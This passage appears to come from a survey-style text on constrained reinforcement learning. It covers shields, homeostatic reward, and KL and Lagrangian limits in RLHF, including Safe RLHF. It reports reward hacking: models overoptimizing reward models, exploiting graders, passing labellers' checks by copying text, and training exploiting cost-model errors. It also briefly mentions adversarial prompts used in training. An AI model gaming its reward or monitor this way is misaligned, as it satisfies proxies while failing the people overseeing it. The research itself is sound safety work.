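An agent that never experiences a collision may not learn to avoid one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this in Snake by running trained agents with the shield switched off. The agent trained without a shield did better than every agent trained with one. Punishing the agent with −100 for each blocked action didn't solve the problem, likely because the punishment was for moves that might have led to a collision later, not for the collision itself.

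If the designer wants to remove the shield eventually, removing it gradually helps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) applies the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent begins to experience the results of its own unsafe choices. This suits cases where those results are unfortunate but not dangerous.

Otherwise the simplest answer is to leave the shield on. With the shield active, all the Snake agents performed about equally well. Oh and colleagues prove a general result for filters that intervene only when an action would take the system outside the largest possible safe set. An agent that learns the best policy with such a filter on, and keeps it on, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, agents trained with a filter never violated the limits and earned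 at least as much reward as unfiltered agents.

Training with a filter can also prevent a lot of damage. In *ShieldNN* (2020), an agent trained without a filter to avoid obstacles still hit them in 47 percent of runs after 60,000 training runs. With the filter, the collision rate was close to zero throughout, and the agent collected 28 percent more reward.

Relying on a shield does little harm while the shield works, but it makes a failure worse because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions itself.

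### The four questions

Staying further inside the limits earns no extra reward, so the agent chooses among the water levels the shield accepts by energy use alone. Punishing the agent for blocked actions can disturb this choice. In the grid world with the moving opponent, robots punished this way settled on a longer route than necessary.

The tank's shield corrects the agent in operation, since it checks the level at every step while connected. It needs no learning to handle every disturbance that the model includes. But unlike an integral controller, it doesn't adjust its thresholds when the tank repeatedly comes closer to overflowing than expected.

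The shield blocks violations no matter how much reward they would bring. If energy became a thousand times more expensive, the shield would still permit exactly the same valve movements. Under a probabilistic shield, the agent can take the tolerated risk wherever it earns the most reward, but if the shield guarantees a limit on total risk, the agent can't exceed that limit for any reward.

The fourth question is whether a fixed reward would do the same, and defenders of reward have a strong case that it would. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the shielded tank as a new Markov decision process with fewer actions, in which the state includes the shield's record, such as how long the valve has held its position. The agent in this process simply maximizes reward. The limit has moved from the objective to the set of allowed actions, as it did for the agents with budgets they could never exceed.

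*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that a designer can often do without the shield. It proves that in systems without randomness, some finite penalty for failure makes the best policy safe, with as much reward as any safe policy can get. In theory a larger penalty works just as well, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value, unlike in the two-state problem. The water tank result is consistent with this, since the unshielded agents also reached an optimal policy.

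The two methods still differ in practice. Designers often can't calculate how large the penalty has to be, and a very large one can make learning harder. In the grid world with bombs, an unshielded robot with a large penalty never reached the highest reward. An agent also learns nothing from a penalty until it has failed at least once, whereas a shield with a correct model protects the tank from the start of training.

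## Agents rewarded for keeping their needs at a set point

The shield restricted the agent's actions without changing its reward. Regulation can also be built into the reward, so that an agent earns reward only by bringing its internal quantities closer to their set points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents a theory of this kind, which Keramati and Gutkin first published in 2011 to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs.

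The theory fills a gap in both reinforcement learning and feedback models of hunger. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal learns to get rewards, but not why food is rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one. Feedback models explain why a deficit triggers eating, but not how the animal learns the long series of steps that leads to a meal.

### From drive to reward

Each internal quantity, such as blood glucose or body temperature, has a level h and a set point h*. The drive D measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

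D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m).

The exponents n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. When both equal 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and m larger than 1, because the model then matches several facts about animal behaviour. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Take a single need with a set point of 10, and let n be 4 and m be 2. The drive is then the square of the deviation. An animal whose level is 7 eats one unit of food at a time:

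| Unit of food | Level afterwards | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Third | 10 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fourth | 11 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fifth | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The food stays the same, and only the state of the body changes its value. An animal that started at 5 would get a reward of 9 for its first unit, which fits the finding that rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. A second need lowers the value of food. If the animal at level 7 is also 4 units short of water, the first unit of food is worth about 1.9 instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

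### Why maximizing this reward minimizes deviation

Let d₀ be the drive at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on the drives after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

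The agent can't change d₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the policy with the largest total reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. The argument holds for any bounded drive function, and taking averages extends it to random outcomes.

We can check the formula on the animal in the table. If it eats three units and then stays at its set point, its rewards with γ = 0.9 add up to 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51. The formula gives 9 − 0.1 × (4 + 0.9), which is also 8.51.

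When γ equals 1, the second term vanishes and the total reward depends only on the starting and final levels. Suppose the animal's level first drops from 7 to 6, and then it eats four units. Its rewards are −7, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which add up to 9, the same total as for eating at once. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns about 6.2. Keramati and Gutkin compare the undiscounted case to a hill walk in which climbs and descents cancel, so a walker who counts only net height has no reason to prefer the valley. They conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

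That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the agent instead paid a penalty equal to its drive at every step, an undiscounted agent with a fixed number of steps would still avoid the detour. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mention a connection to reward shaping that makes the reason visible. Shaping adds terms to a reward that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

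dₜ − dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − γdₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)dₜ₊₁.

The discounted sum of the first part is always d₀, whatever the agent does, so that part is only shaping. The second part is a penalty on the drive, and it disappears at γ = 1. The theory therefore amounts to an ordinary fixed penalty for being away from the set point, plus a helpful signal at each step about whether the agent is getting closer to it.

### Acting before there is an error

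Simple feedback, like that in a thermostat, would also stop an animal from eating past its set point, but the reward formulation can account for how animals learn to prepare for a predictable disturbance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, researchers gave animals a distinctive cue before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

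Feedback on the current error can't make an agent warm itself when a cue predicts a drop in temperature, because there is no error yet. For a reward-maximizing agent, warming itself in advance is the best policy. Suppose the temperature is about to drop by 4° and the drive is the squared deviation from the set point. If the agent does nothing, its drive is 0 before the drop and 16 after it. If it first warms itself by 2°, its drive is 4 both before and after the drop, so it accepts a small punishment to avoid a large one. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to respond to the cue in this way.

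Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a more elaborate case. An infection disturbs one internal quantity, the body raises its temperature, and the higher temperature helps to clear the infection. The total deviation from the set points grows before it shrinks. The filter on the robot arm would have ruled this out, because it required its Lyapunov function to shrink at every moment. The homeostatic agent can allow the temporary rise because it only has to keep the discounted sum of deviations small.

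Other theories explain anticipation with a moving set point, an idea physiologists call allostasis. A cue for cold would raise the target temperature, and ordinary feedback would then warm the body. Yoshida and colleagues allow for moving set points and cite a version of the theory that models escalating cocaine use. But they also note that a learning agent with fixed set points can look as if its set points were moving.

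A moving set point makes the reward less reliable. In the food example, lowering the set point from 10 to 7 would cut the drive from 9 to 0 without the agent eating anything. If the agent can influence its own set points and the reward counts that reduction, the easiest way to earn reward is to move the set points to match the body's current state. Maximizing reward is then no longer the same as keeping the body healthy, so someone or something outside the agent's control has to choose the set points.

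### A body that runs down by itself

In the original theory the internal state doesn't change unless the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that such an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. They give the agent a body that drifts away from its set points by itself, and they let time run continuously. The equivalence becomes

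V = d + ln(γ) J,

where V is the discounted reward from now on, d the present drive and J the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, a larger V again means a smaller J.

The simulated agent moves around a closed two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed places. It can walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Besides its four supplies, it has to manage muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. Muscle fatigue first prevents it from running and then from walking, and past a certain lack of sleep it can only sleep. The agent starts without knowing where the resources are or how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how actions change the agent's state, and another estimates J.

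After training, Laurencon and colleagues plotted the estimated J across the space for an agent that had run out of one resource and was otherwise at its set points. Whichever of the four resources was missing, the values were lowest near it, so the agent had learned which places were good for which need. This is more a demonstration than a test, because they compared the agent with no other method and reported no measure of how closely it held its levels. The simulation was also deterministic. The agent had to learn everything except the drive function, which was supplied at the start.

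### Whether regulation was reward maximization all along

Keramati and Gutkin call reward-seeking and physiological stability "two sides of the same coin". A defender of reward maximization could go further and argue that regulators have always been reward maximizers, which engineers described in different terms.

One argument for this view concerns bodies without a stored set point. Some biologists think that weight, for example, just settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe such a system with a drive function that is lowest where the system settles. This is right for a system with a stable resting point, but it doesn't explain why the system settles there. The proportional heater from the first section settled at 15° although its set point was 20°. An observer could write down a drive that is lowest at 15° and say that the heater minimizes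 it. The function would describe the heater correctly without explaining why the room is cold or how to fix it.

The proof connects two optimization problems, minimizing deviation and maximizing reward, but it doesn't show that a regulating device must solve either one. A thermostat, for example, only compares one reading with one target, without evaluating alternatives. The usual drive also doesn't fit Ashby's essential variables, because he treated all values within the limits as equally good, while the drive keeps falling until the variable reaches the set point. A designer can fix this by making the drive zero throughout the range within the limits, and the proof still holds.

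The larger difficulty is that the drive function already contains everything that makes the behaviour regulation, including the set points and the exchange rates between needs. Suppose an animal dies when it is more than 4 units short of either food or water. With n = 4 and m = 2, being 3.5 units short of both gives a drive of 17.3, while being 4.1 units short of food alone gives 16.8. The agent therefore prefers the second state, which kills it. Raising n to 5 reverses this preference, but the agent would still prefer the fatal state to being 3.9 units short of both. A limit of 4 units on each shortfall would rule out the fatal state in all these cases without any tuning.

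The drive is still safer than a plain weighted sum of quantities, in which a large enough surplus of water could make up for any shortage of food. Under a drive, water beyond its set point adds no reward, so only reducing another deficit can offset hunger. The drive also penalizes swings that a limit on the average allows. The house that is at 10° in half of all winters and at 30° in the rest has a squared deviation of 100 every winter. Keramati and Gutkin's agent likewise learned to prefer a steady food supply to a risky one with the same average.

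But a steep drive does not guarantee that an agent will stay within a limit. In another simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent began 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions were good. Over a million steps it never strayed further than 40 units, and they suggest that animals could learn in this way to avoid deadly states without visiting them. Among 100,000 other agents, each running for 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61 units. If a deviation of 50 were fatal, at least one of those agents would have died while learning.

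Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, show that what an agent looks after depends on how its drive is defined. In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. When the agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely passed food, whether or not it could observe the partner's energy level. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to its own with a weight of 0.5. The proof of equivalence holds whether or not the partner's drive is included, and it does not determine what the weight should be.

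### When the reward and the body come apart

The equivalence also requires the reward to reflect the true effect on the body. Animals seem to estimate that effect from taste. In one experiment, thirsty animals kept working for water that they drank, but not for the same amount delivered straight into the stomach, even though both counted toward the point at which they stopped. Keramati and Gutkin therefore compute the reward from what the mouth senses, and the change in internal state from what the body receives. They suggest that animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories, because its sweetness makes them overestimate its value.

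For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T that doesn't depend on need, so the reward is the reduction in drive plus T. With T = 2 in the food example, the fourth unit gives a reward of −1 + 2 = 1, and an animal that looks only at the next bite eats it. The fifth gives −3 + 2 = −1, so the animal stops one unit above its set point. In their simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point and agents with tasty food settled above it. The overshoot stays finite because drive rises more steeply farther from the set point, but even a modest reward that doesn't depend on need can shift the level the agent maintains.

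### Language models with two levels to maintain

A language model can receive set points in plain words, without training on a drive. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether this is enough for the model to keep to them. They used two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and ran each task ten times per model, with 100 steps per run.

In the main task, the model managed two independent levels, each with a target of 100. At every step it chose how much to consume for each level, and small random changes pushed the levels up or down. It earned one point per unit consumed. At each step when a level was more than 10 from its target, the model lost ten points per unit of deviation. The prompt contained the whole history of levels, actions and rewards, with a separate reward for each objective and no total.

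With one level to maintain, both models mostly succeeded, and they consumed nothing when the level was too high. With two levels, both models had runs in which one level climbed far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within the permitted band for 42 steps and then let the second level rise until it ended 227 above the target. In another, it began raising its consumption by 5 units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and one level was 10,984 too high. At that step the model gained 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 in penalties.

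An agent that consumed exactly the current shortfall, and nothing during a surplus, would have kept both levels near their targets. This rule is proportional control with a gain of one, applied to each level separately.

Another task had no set points. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, which began at 110 and 120. The reward grew only with the logarithm of each total and included a penalty for imbalance. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second remained at 154. An even split would have earned about 337 points from the two totals instead of 254. The imbalance penalty in the last step alone was 460. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the prompt improved the results, but some runs still failed.

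Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as similar to those of a runaway optimizer. The models' actions do resemble a runaway optimizer's, but a model that maximized the displayed points would have stopped almost at once. Consumption that goes 15, 20, 25, 30 looks just as much like a model continuing a number pattern in its own history. They list this as a possible explanation, along with a fallback to maximization and training methods that add objectives together, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Hiding the points and showing only the levels would help to do so, and they raise this as an open question.

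In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta present selected runs without failure rates, so it is also unclear how often the failures happen. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the trouble starts at a different step in each run and affects sometimes one objective and sometimes the other. They add that a model usually doesn't recover once it has gone wrong. A count of failed runs would have avoided the problem with averages. Both models were small and are now two years old, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

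The experiment shows that a model can receive a set point, a measurement and a penalty at every step and still fail to regulate if nothing reliably turns the error into a correction. It isn't evidence against homeostatic reward, because neither model had been trained with such a reward.

### The four questions

Agents rewarded for keeping their needs at a set point are the clearest case in which a fixed reward is enough. When the state includes the agent's internal levels, the reward is a fixed function of those levels, and the agent needs no multiplier or separate controller. The only complication is a moving set point, which can be handled by adding the set point to the state too.

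The agent earns reward for any progress toward the set point and loses reward for overshooting it, so it has no range in which it is indifferent unless the designer builds one into the drive.

A trained agent that senses its own levels corrects them as it runs. If food lost half its nourishment, each meal would raise the level by less, and the remaining hunger would prompt the agent to eat again. But a fixed policy with no memory doesn't accumulate the error, so, like the heater without a store, it could settle somewhat short of the set point until further learning corrected the shortfall.

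An agent rewarded for keeping its needs at a set point can still violate a limit if doing so brings enough reward. Relief of one need can outweigh a dangerous deficit in another, and any reward from outside the drive, like the pleasure of tasty food, can hold a level away from its set point for as long as that reward lasts.

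## Language models trained under a limit

The language models that had to maintain two levels received their targets in a prompt and had no training for the task. Developers more often apply limits during training, where a controller or a multiplier can enforce them.

### Why a learned reward needs a limit

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model is then trained on new prompts, with the reward model's score as its reward. This score only approximates what people want, so too much training eventually produces responses that score well without being good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward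 Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As training raised the smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

They measured how far training had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π, ρ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ],

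where ρ is the original model, π is the trained one, and the average is over prompts x and the trained model's responses y. The unit is the nat. At a divergence of 6 nats, a typical response is about e⁶, or 400, times as probable under the trained model as under the original. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and training past that point makes the responses worse. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers later found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from human comparisons directly, without a reward model.

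### Steering the distance from the original model

An early safeguard was a penalty on divergence. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to write summaries. They replaced the reward model's score r with

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

so that the average penalty is β times the divergence. This keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores. It also keeps the stories coherent, which mattered because the people comparing them judged only their style.

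Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2,

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

The target was 6 nats for descriptive stories and 10 for cheerful ones. Suppose the target is 10, β starts at 0.1, and the measured divergences in three steps are 15, 11 and 9:

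| Step | Divergence | Error e | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.1020 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.1030 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.1 | 0.1020 |

After the third step the divergence is below the target, yet β is still higher than at the start. A penalty proportional to the error would by now have dropped below its starting value. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller", and each change in log β is indeed roughly proportional to the error. But the changes add up. After T steps,

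log β = log β₀ + Σ log(1 + 0.1eₜ) ≈ log β₀ + 0.1 Σ eₜ.

The approximation is close because 0.1e is never larger than 0.02. The errors in the table add up to 0.2, so the approximation gives a β of 0.1 × exp(0.02), or 0.1020, the same as the exact rule. The logarithm of the penalty is therefore a running store of past errors, like the heater's, and the rule is integral control. It is slow because β changes by at most 2 percent per step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps, however far the model has drifted.

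A fixed β could in principle do the same job. For any β, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β).

If the original model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the trained model chooses the better one 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and 88 percent with β = 0.5. Each β has exactly one best policy, just as each weight did in the two-state problem once the agent had an entropy bonus. A developer who knew the right β could set it in advance, as long as training reached the best policy. But Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policies and the best ones after the usual amount of training.

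A limit on divergence controls how far the model moves, but not in which direction. The summarizing models, which had a fixed β, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. The paid labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles. Copying made the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers were using it as a quick check for accuracy, in which case the models were learning to pass that check.

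Gao and colleagues found that a divergence penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the true score was about the same with the penalty as without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A recent experiment supports this finding. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model learned to exploit the model grading it to a similar extent with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

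### Stopping a reward where it stops being useful

Another approach is to limit the reward itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. The first, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the line a person wrote. The second is 1 if the new line has the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

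To find where each reward stopped tracking quality, Moskovitz and colleagues trained models on one reward at a time and regularly checked a separate evaluation score. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and they call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the results of all ten runs and took its highest point as a joint target. The thresholds in their experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

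They then swapped the roles of reward and limit. The model's main objective became staying close to the original GPT-2, subject to both rewards reaching their thresholds. The thresholds were minimums in one version and exact targets in another. With exact targets the multiplier can be negative, which makes the threshold a set point. If the intent score climbs to 0.52, the model eventually gets more reward by lowering it.

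Both versions scored better in evaluation than ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the fixed weights also had ten runs of tuning. The version with exact targets did slightly better than the other, probably because the other let the intent score drift past its proxy point. It was also more stable than ordinary training when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on locating the peak fairly accurately.

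Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a fixed reward with a set point built in, which penalized the squared distance between each reward and its threshold. It did worse than both of these versions, perhaps partly because a single line's intent score is either 0 or 1, while the target of 0.48 is an average. The penalty for a line is (0 − 0.48)² = 0.23 if the intent is wrong and (1 − 0.48)² = 0.27 if it is right, so this term slightly favours getting every line wrong. The floor in the two-state problem, which also applied to an average, caused the same difficulty.

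The experiment is a demonstration on a small model. The evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of wording and variety, which Moskovitz and colleagues chose because it showed the rise and fall they wanted to study. The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality to locate the peak. To find it with less work, they used a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method with a language model as the reward model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times and used the most conservative result.

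### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known use of a CMDP for language models, has a separate model for harm. The work started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to about half of the test prompts. Seventy annotators marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime can therefore rank low for helpfulness and high for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other more often on the separate questions (69 and 67 percent) than on a single overall preference (62 percent).

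The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, whose score is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0, but they considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training. In the next two it was −3, which leaves a margin.

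The multiplier λ follows

log λ ← log λ + αλ(average cost − limit).

With α = 0.04, a limit of −3 and an average cost of −1, the bracket is 2, and λ rises from 1 to 1.08. Like Ziegler and colleagues' rule, this one accumulates errors in the logarithm of the multiplier, but the extra factor of λ makes a small multiplier slow to recover. If λ had fallen to 0.1 and the average cost stayed at −1, returning to 1 would take over a hundred updates, compared with about 30 without the extra factor.

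Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. In each round they collected new responses from the latest model, had people label them, and retrained the reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts meant to provoke harmful responses and added the successful ones to the training data. Human labellers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Its helpfulness ratings also rose.

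The Safe RLHF paper also tested whether the multiplier mattered by training models on the reward minus a fixed weight times the cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two objectives together, according to GPT-4's judgments of the responses.

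The comparison is good evidence that a fixed weight is hard to choose, but weaker evidence that no fixed weight would work. The grid was coarse, and a fairer test would have fixed the weight near the value where the multiplier settled. The comparison also covers only the first round, so it doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed to the final 2.45 percent and how much the new data and the attacks did.

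### Recent training recipes

The divergence penalty is still in use, usually with a fixed weight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as typical of RLHF. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization.

Practice varies more when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common weight for such tasks but leaves the penalty out of its own standard recipe. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 for small models trained from scratch. Without the penalty, errors grew during training in tasks where the reward came only at the end. That penalty was on divergence from a recent version of the same policy, so it slowed each change without tying the model to its starting point. For language models solving mathematics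 problems, the paper used a weight of only 0.001.

Unlike the 2019 controller, these recipes don't steer the divergence toward a target. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does adjust the penalty's weight, but separately for each training example. All of these are research papers, so they give little evidence of how the largest companies train their models.

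Adjusted multipliers are now common in research on response length. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, which makes them slow and expensive to run. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, a paper that Szepesvári co-wrote, limit the average length of a response to a budget of B tokens (words or pieces of words). A response of length L has a cost of

max(0, (L − B) / B),

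so there is no credit for finishing under budget. Liu and colleagues had first tried the plain cost (L − B)/B, which kept rewarding shorter responses until they became extremely short. The multiplier itself still follows the plain average.

The multiplier also has a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the cost of the longest possible response and the ceiling are both 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, so even at full length it never scores below a short wrong answer, which earns 0. The ceiling protects accuracy, but it also means the multiplier can't always enforce the budget.

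Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Correct at first attempt | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| Without a length budget | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| With an adjusted multiplier | 50.3% | 2,462 |

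The multiplier more than halved the length of responses with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the reduction would have happened anyway, probably because training cut off all responses at about 4,000 tokens. The method with the fixed penalty also rewards length differently, so the gap between the last two rows isn't due only to the multiplier.

*Leash* (2025) also raises a multiplier when the average response is too long. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem, minimizing response length while keeping accuracy above a threshold. Its multiplier penalizes lost accuracy, and the length budget shrinks while accuracy is high enough.

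Other researchers have extended Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the model generates its response, without changing the model's weights. *CAPO* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged. It uses a second language model to rewrite the standing instructions of a language-model agent, and a multiplier for each limit affects which versions are kept. In its tests, methods with adjusted multipliers stayed within the limits in every domain, but methods with fixed penalties did not.

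### When the cost model is wrong

A cost model is a learned network, so training can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's. If the cost model scores a harmful response as harmless, the response gets no penalty, and training will make it more common if its reward is high. The multiplier can't correct this, because it is adjusted using only the same cost model's scores. The patrolling agent with a broken sensor had a similar problem.

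Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analysed the problem in a system that generates N responses, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the language model. Suppose 1 percent of responses are unsafe but pass the safety check, and the reward model scores them above every safe response. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63 percent for N = 100 and over 99 percent for N = 500. This can happen even when the safety and reward models are accurate on average, because the search picks out the rare cases where both are wrong.

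Wachi and colleagues prove that staying close to the original distribution of accepted responses limits the chance of choosing an unsafe one. For example, if a policy spreads its choices over half of that distribution, the chance in this case is at most 11 percent, however many responses the system generates. But staying close can't remove the unsafe responses that the safety model accepted. The results cover selection among independent samples, not training with a multiplier, though both methods favor the highest-scoring responses that the safety model accepts.

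Human labellers, not the cost model, measured the fall in harmful responses to 2.45 percent under Safe RLHF, so on those test prompts the language model had not merely learned to exploit errors in its cost model. Retraining the cost model in every round also lets people label any new mistakes the language model makes. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Retraining on human labels is also a form of feedback, but it is slow and expensive, and it covers only the prompts that someone thought to try.

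A limit also puts less pressure on the cost model than a large fixed weight does. Once the average cost is low enough, the multiplier falls, and training pushes less toward responses with extremely low cost scores. Dai and colleagues report that by the third round, training mostly maintained the existing level of harmlessness. But the pressure from the reward model remains, and it favours harmful responses that the cost model misses.

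Two later papers address different weaknesses of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. But this guarantee covers only harm as the cost model measures it, so it doesn't protect against a wrong cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes the cost model itself for reacting to particular words instead of their context. It proposes a cost model that takes more account of meaning, and it replaces the adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty.

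The problem is smaller when a program can count the cost, as it can for length but not for harm. A language model can't write text that a token counter will miscount, which may be one reason multipliers work well for length.

### The four questions

Only some of these designs stop giving credit once the model meets the limit. Liu and colleagues define the cost this way, and the exact targets used by Moskovitz and colleagues penalize overshooting. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier can become small but never reaches zero, so a lower cost always earns the model a little more credit. A fixed divergence penalty also always favours staying closer to the original model.

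As with the simulated robots, the multiplier is gone once the model is in use, so nothing corrects the limited quantity. Liu and colleagues trained a model with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The finished model averaged 1,556 tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems but 3,976 on problems from a harder competition. If its users asked only competition questions, its average would stay at about double the budget. If users found a new kind of prompt that made a Safe RLHF model respond harmfully in 20 percent of cases, that rate would persist until its developers ran another round of training or added a separate filter. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model's response.

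During training, a gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation until the multiplier rises high enough, or indefinitely if the multiplier reaches a ceiling first. The trained model can still give a harmful response to one prompt if its responses to others are harmless enough to keep the average cost within the limit. Training can also reinforce any violation that raises reward and that the cost model doesn't detect.

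A fixed reward could in theory produce the same final model in most of these cases. Because Safe RLHF includes a divergence penalty, each value of λ has a single best policy, and someone who knew where λ would settle could use that value from the start. In practice nobody knows the value in advance, and it depends on the prompts, the cost model and the language model, all of which Dai and colleagues changed in every round.
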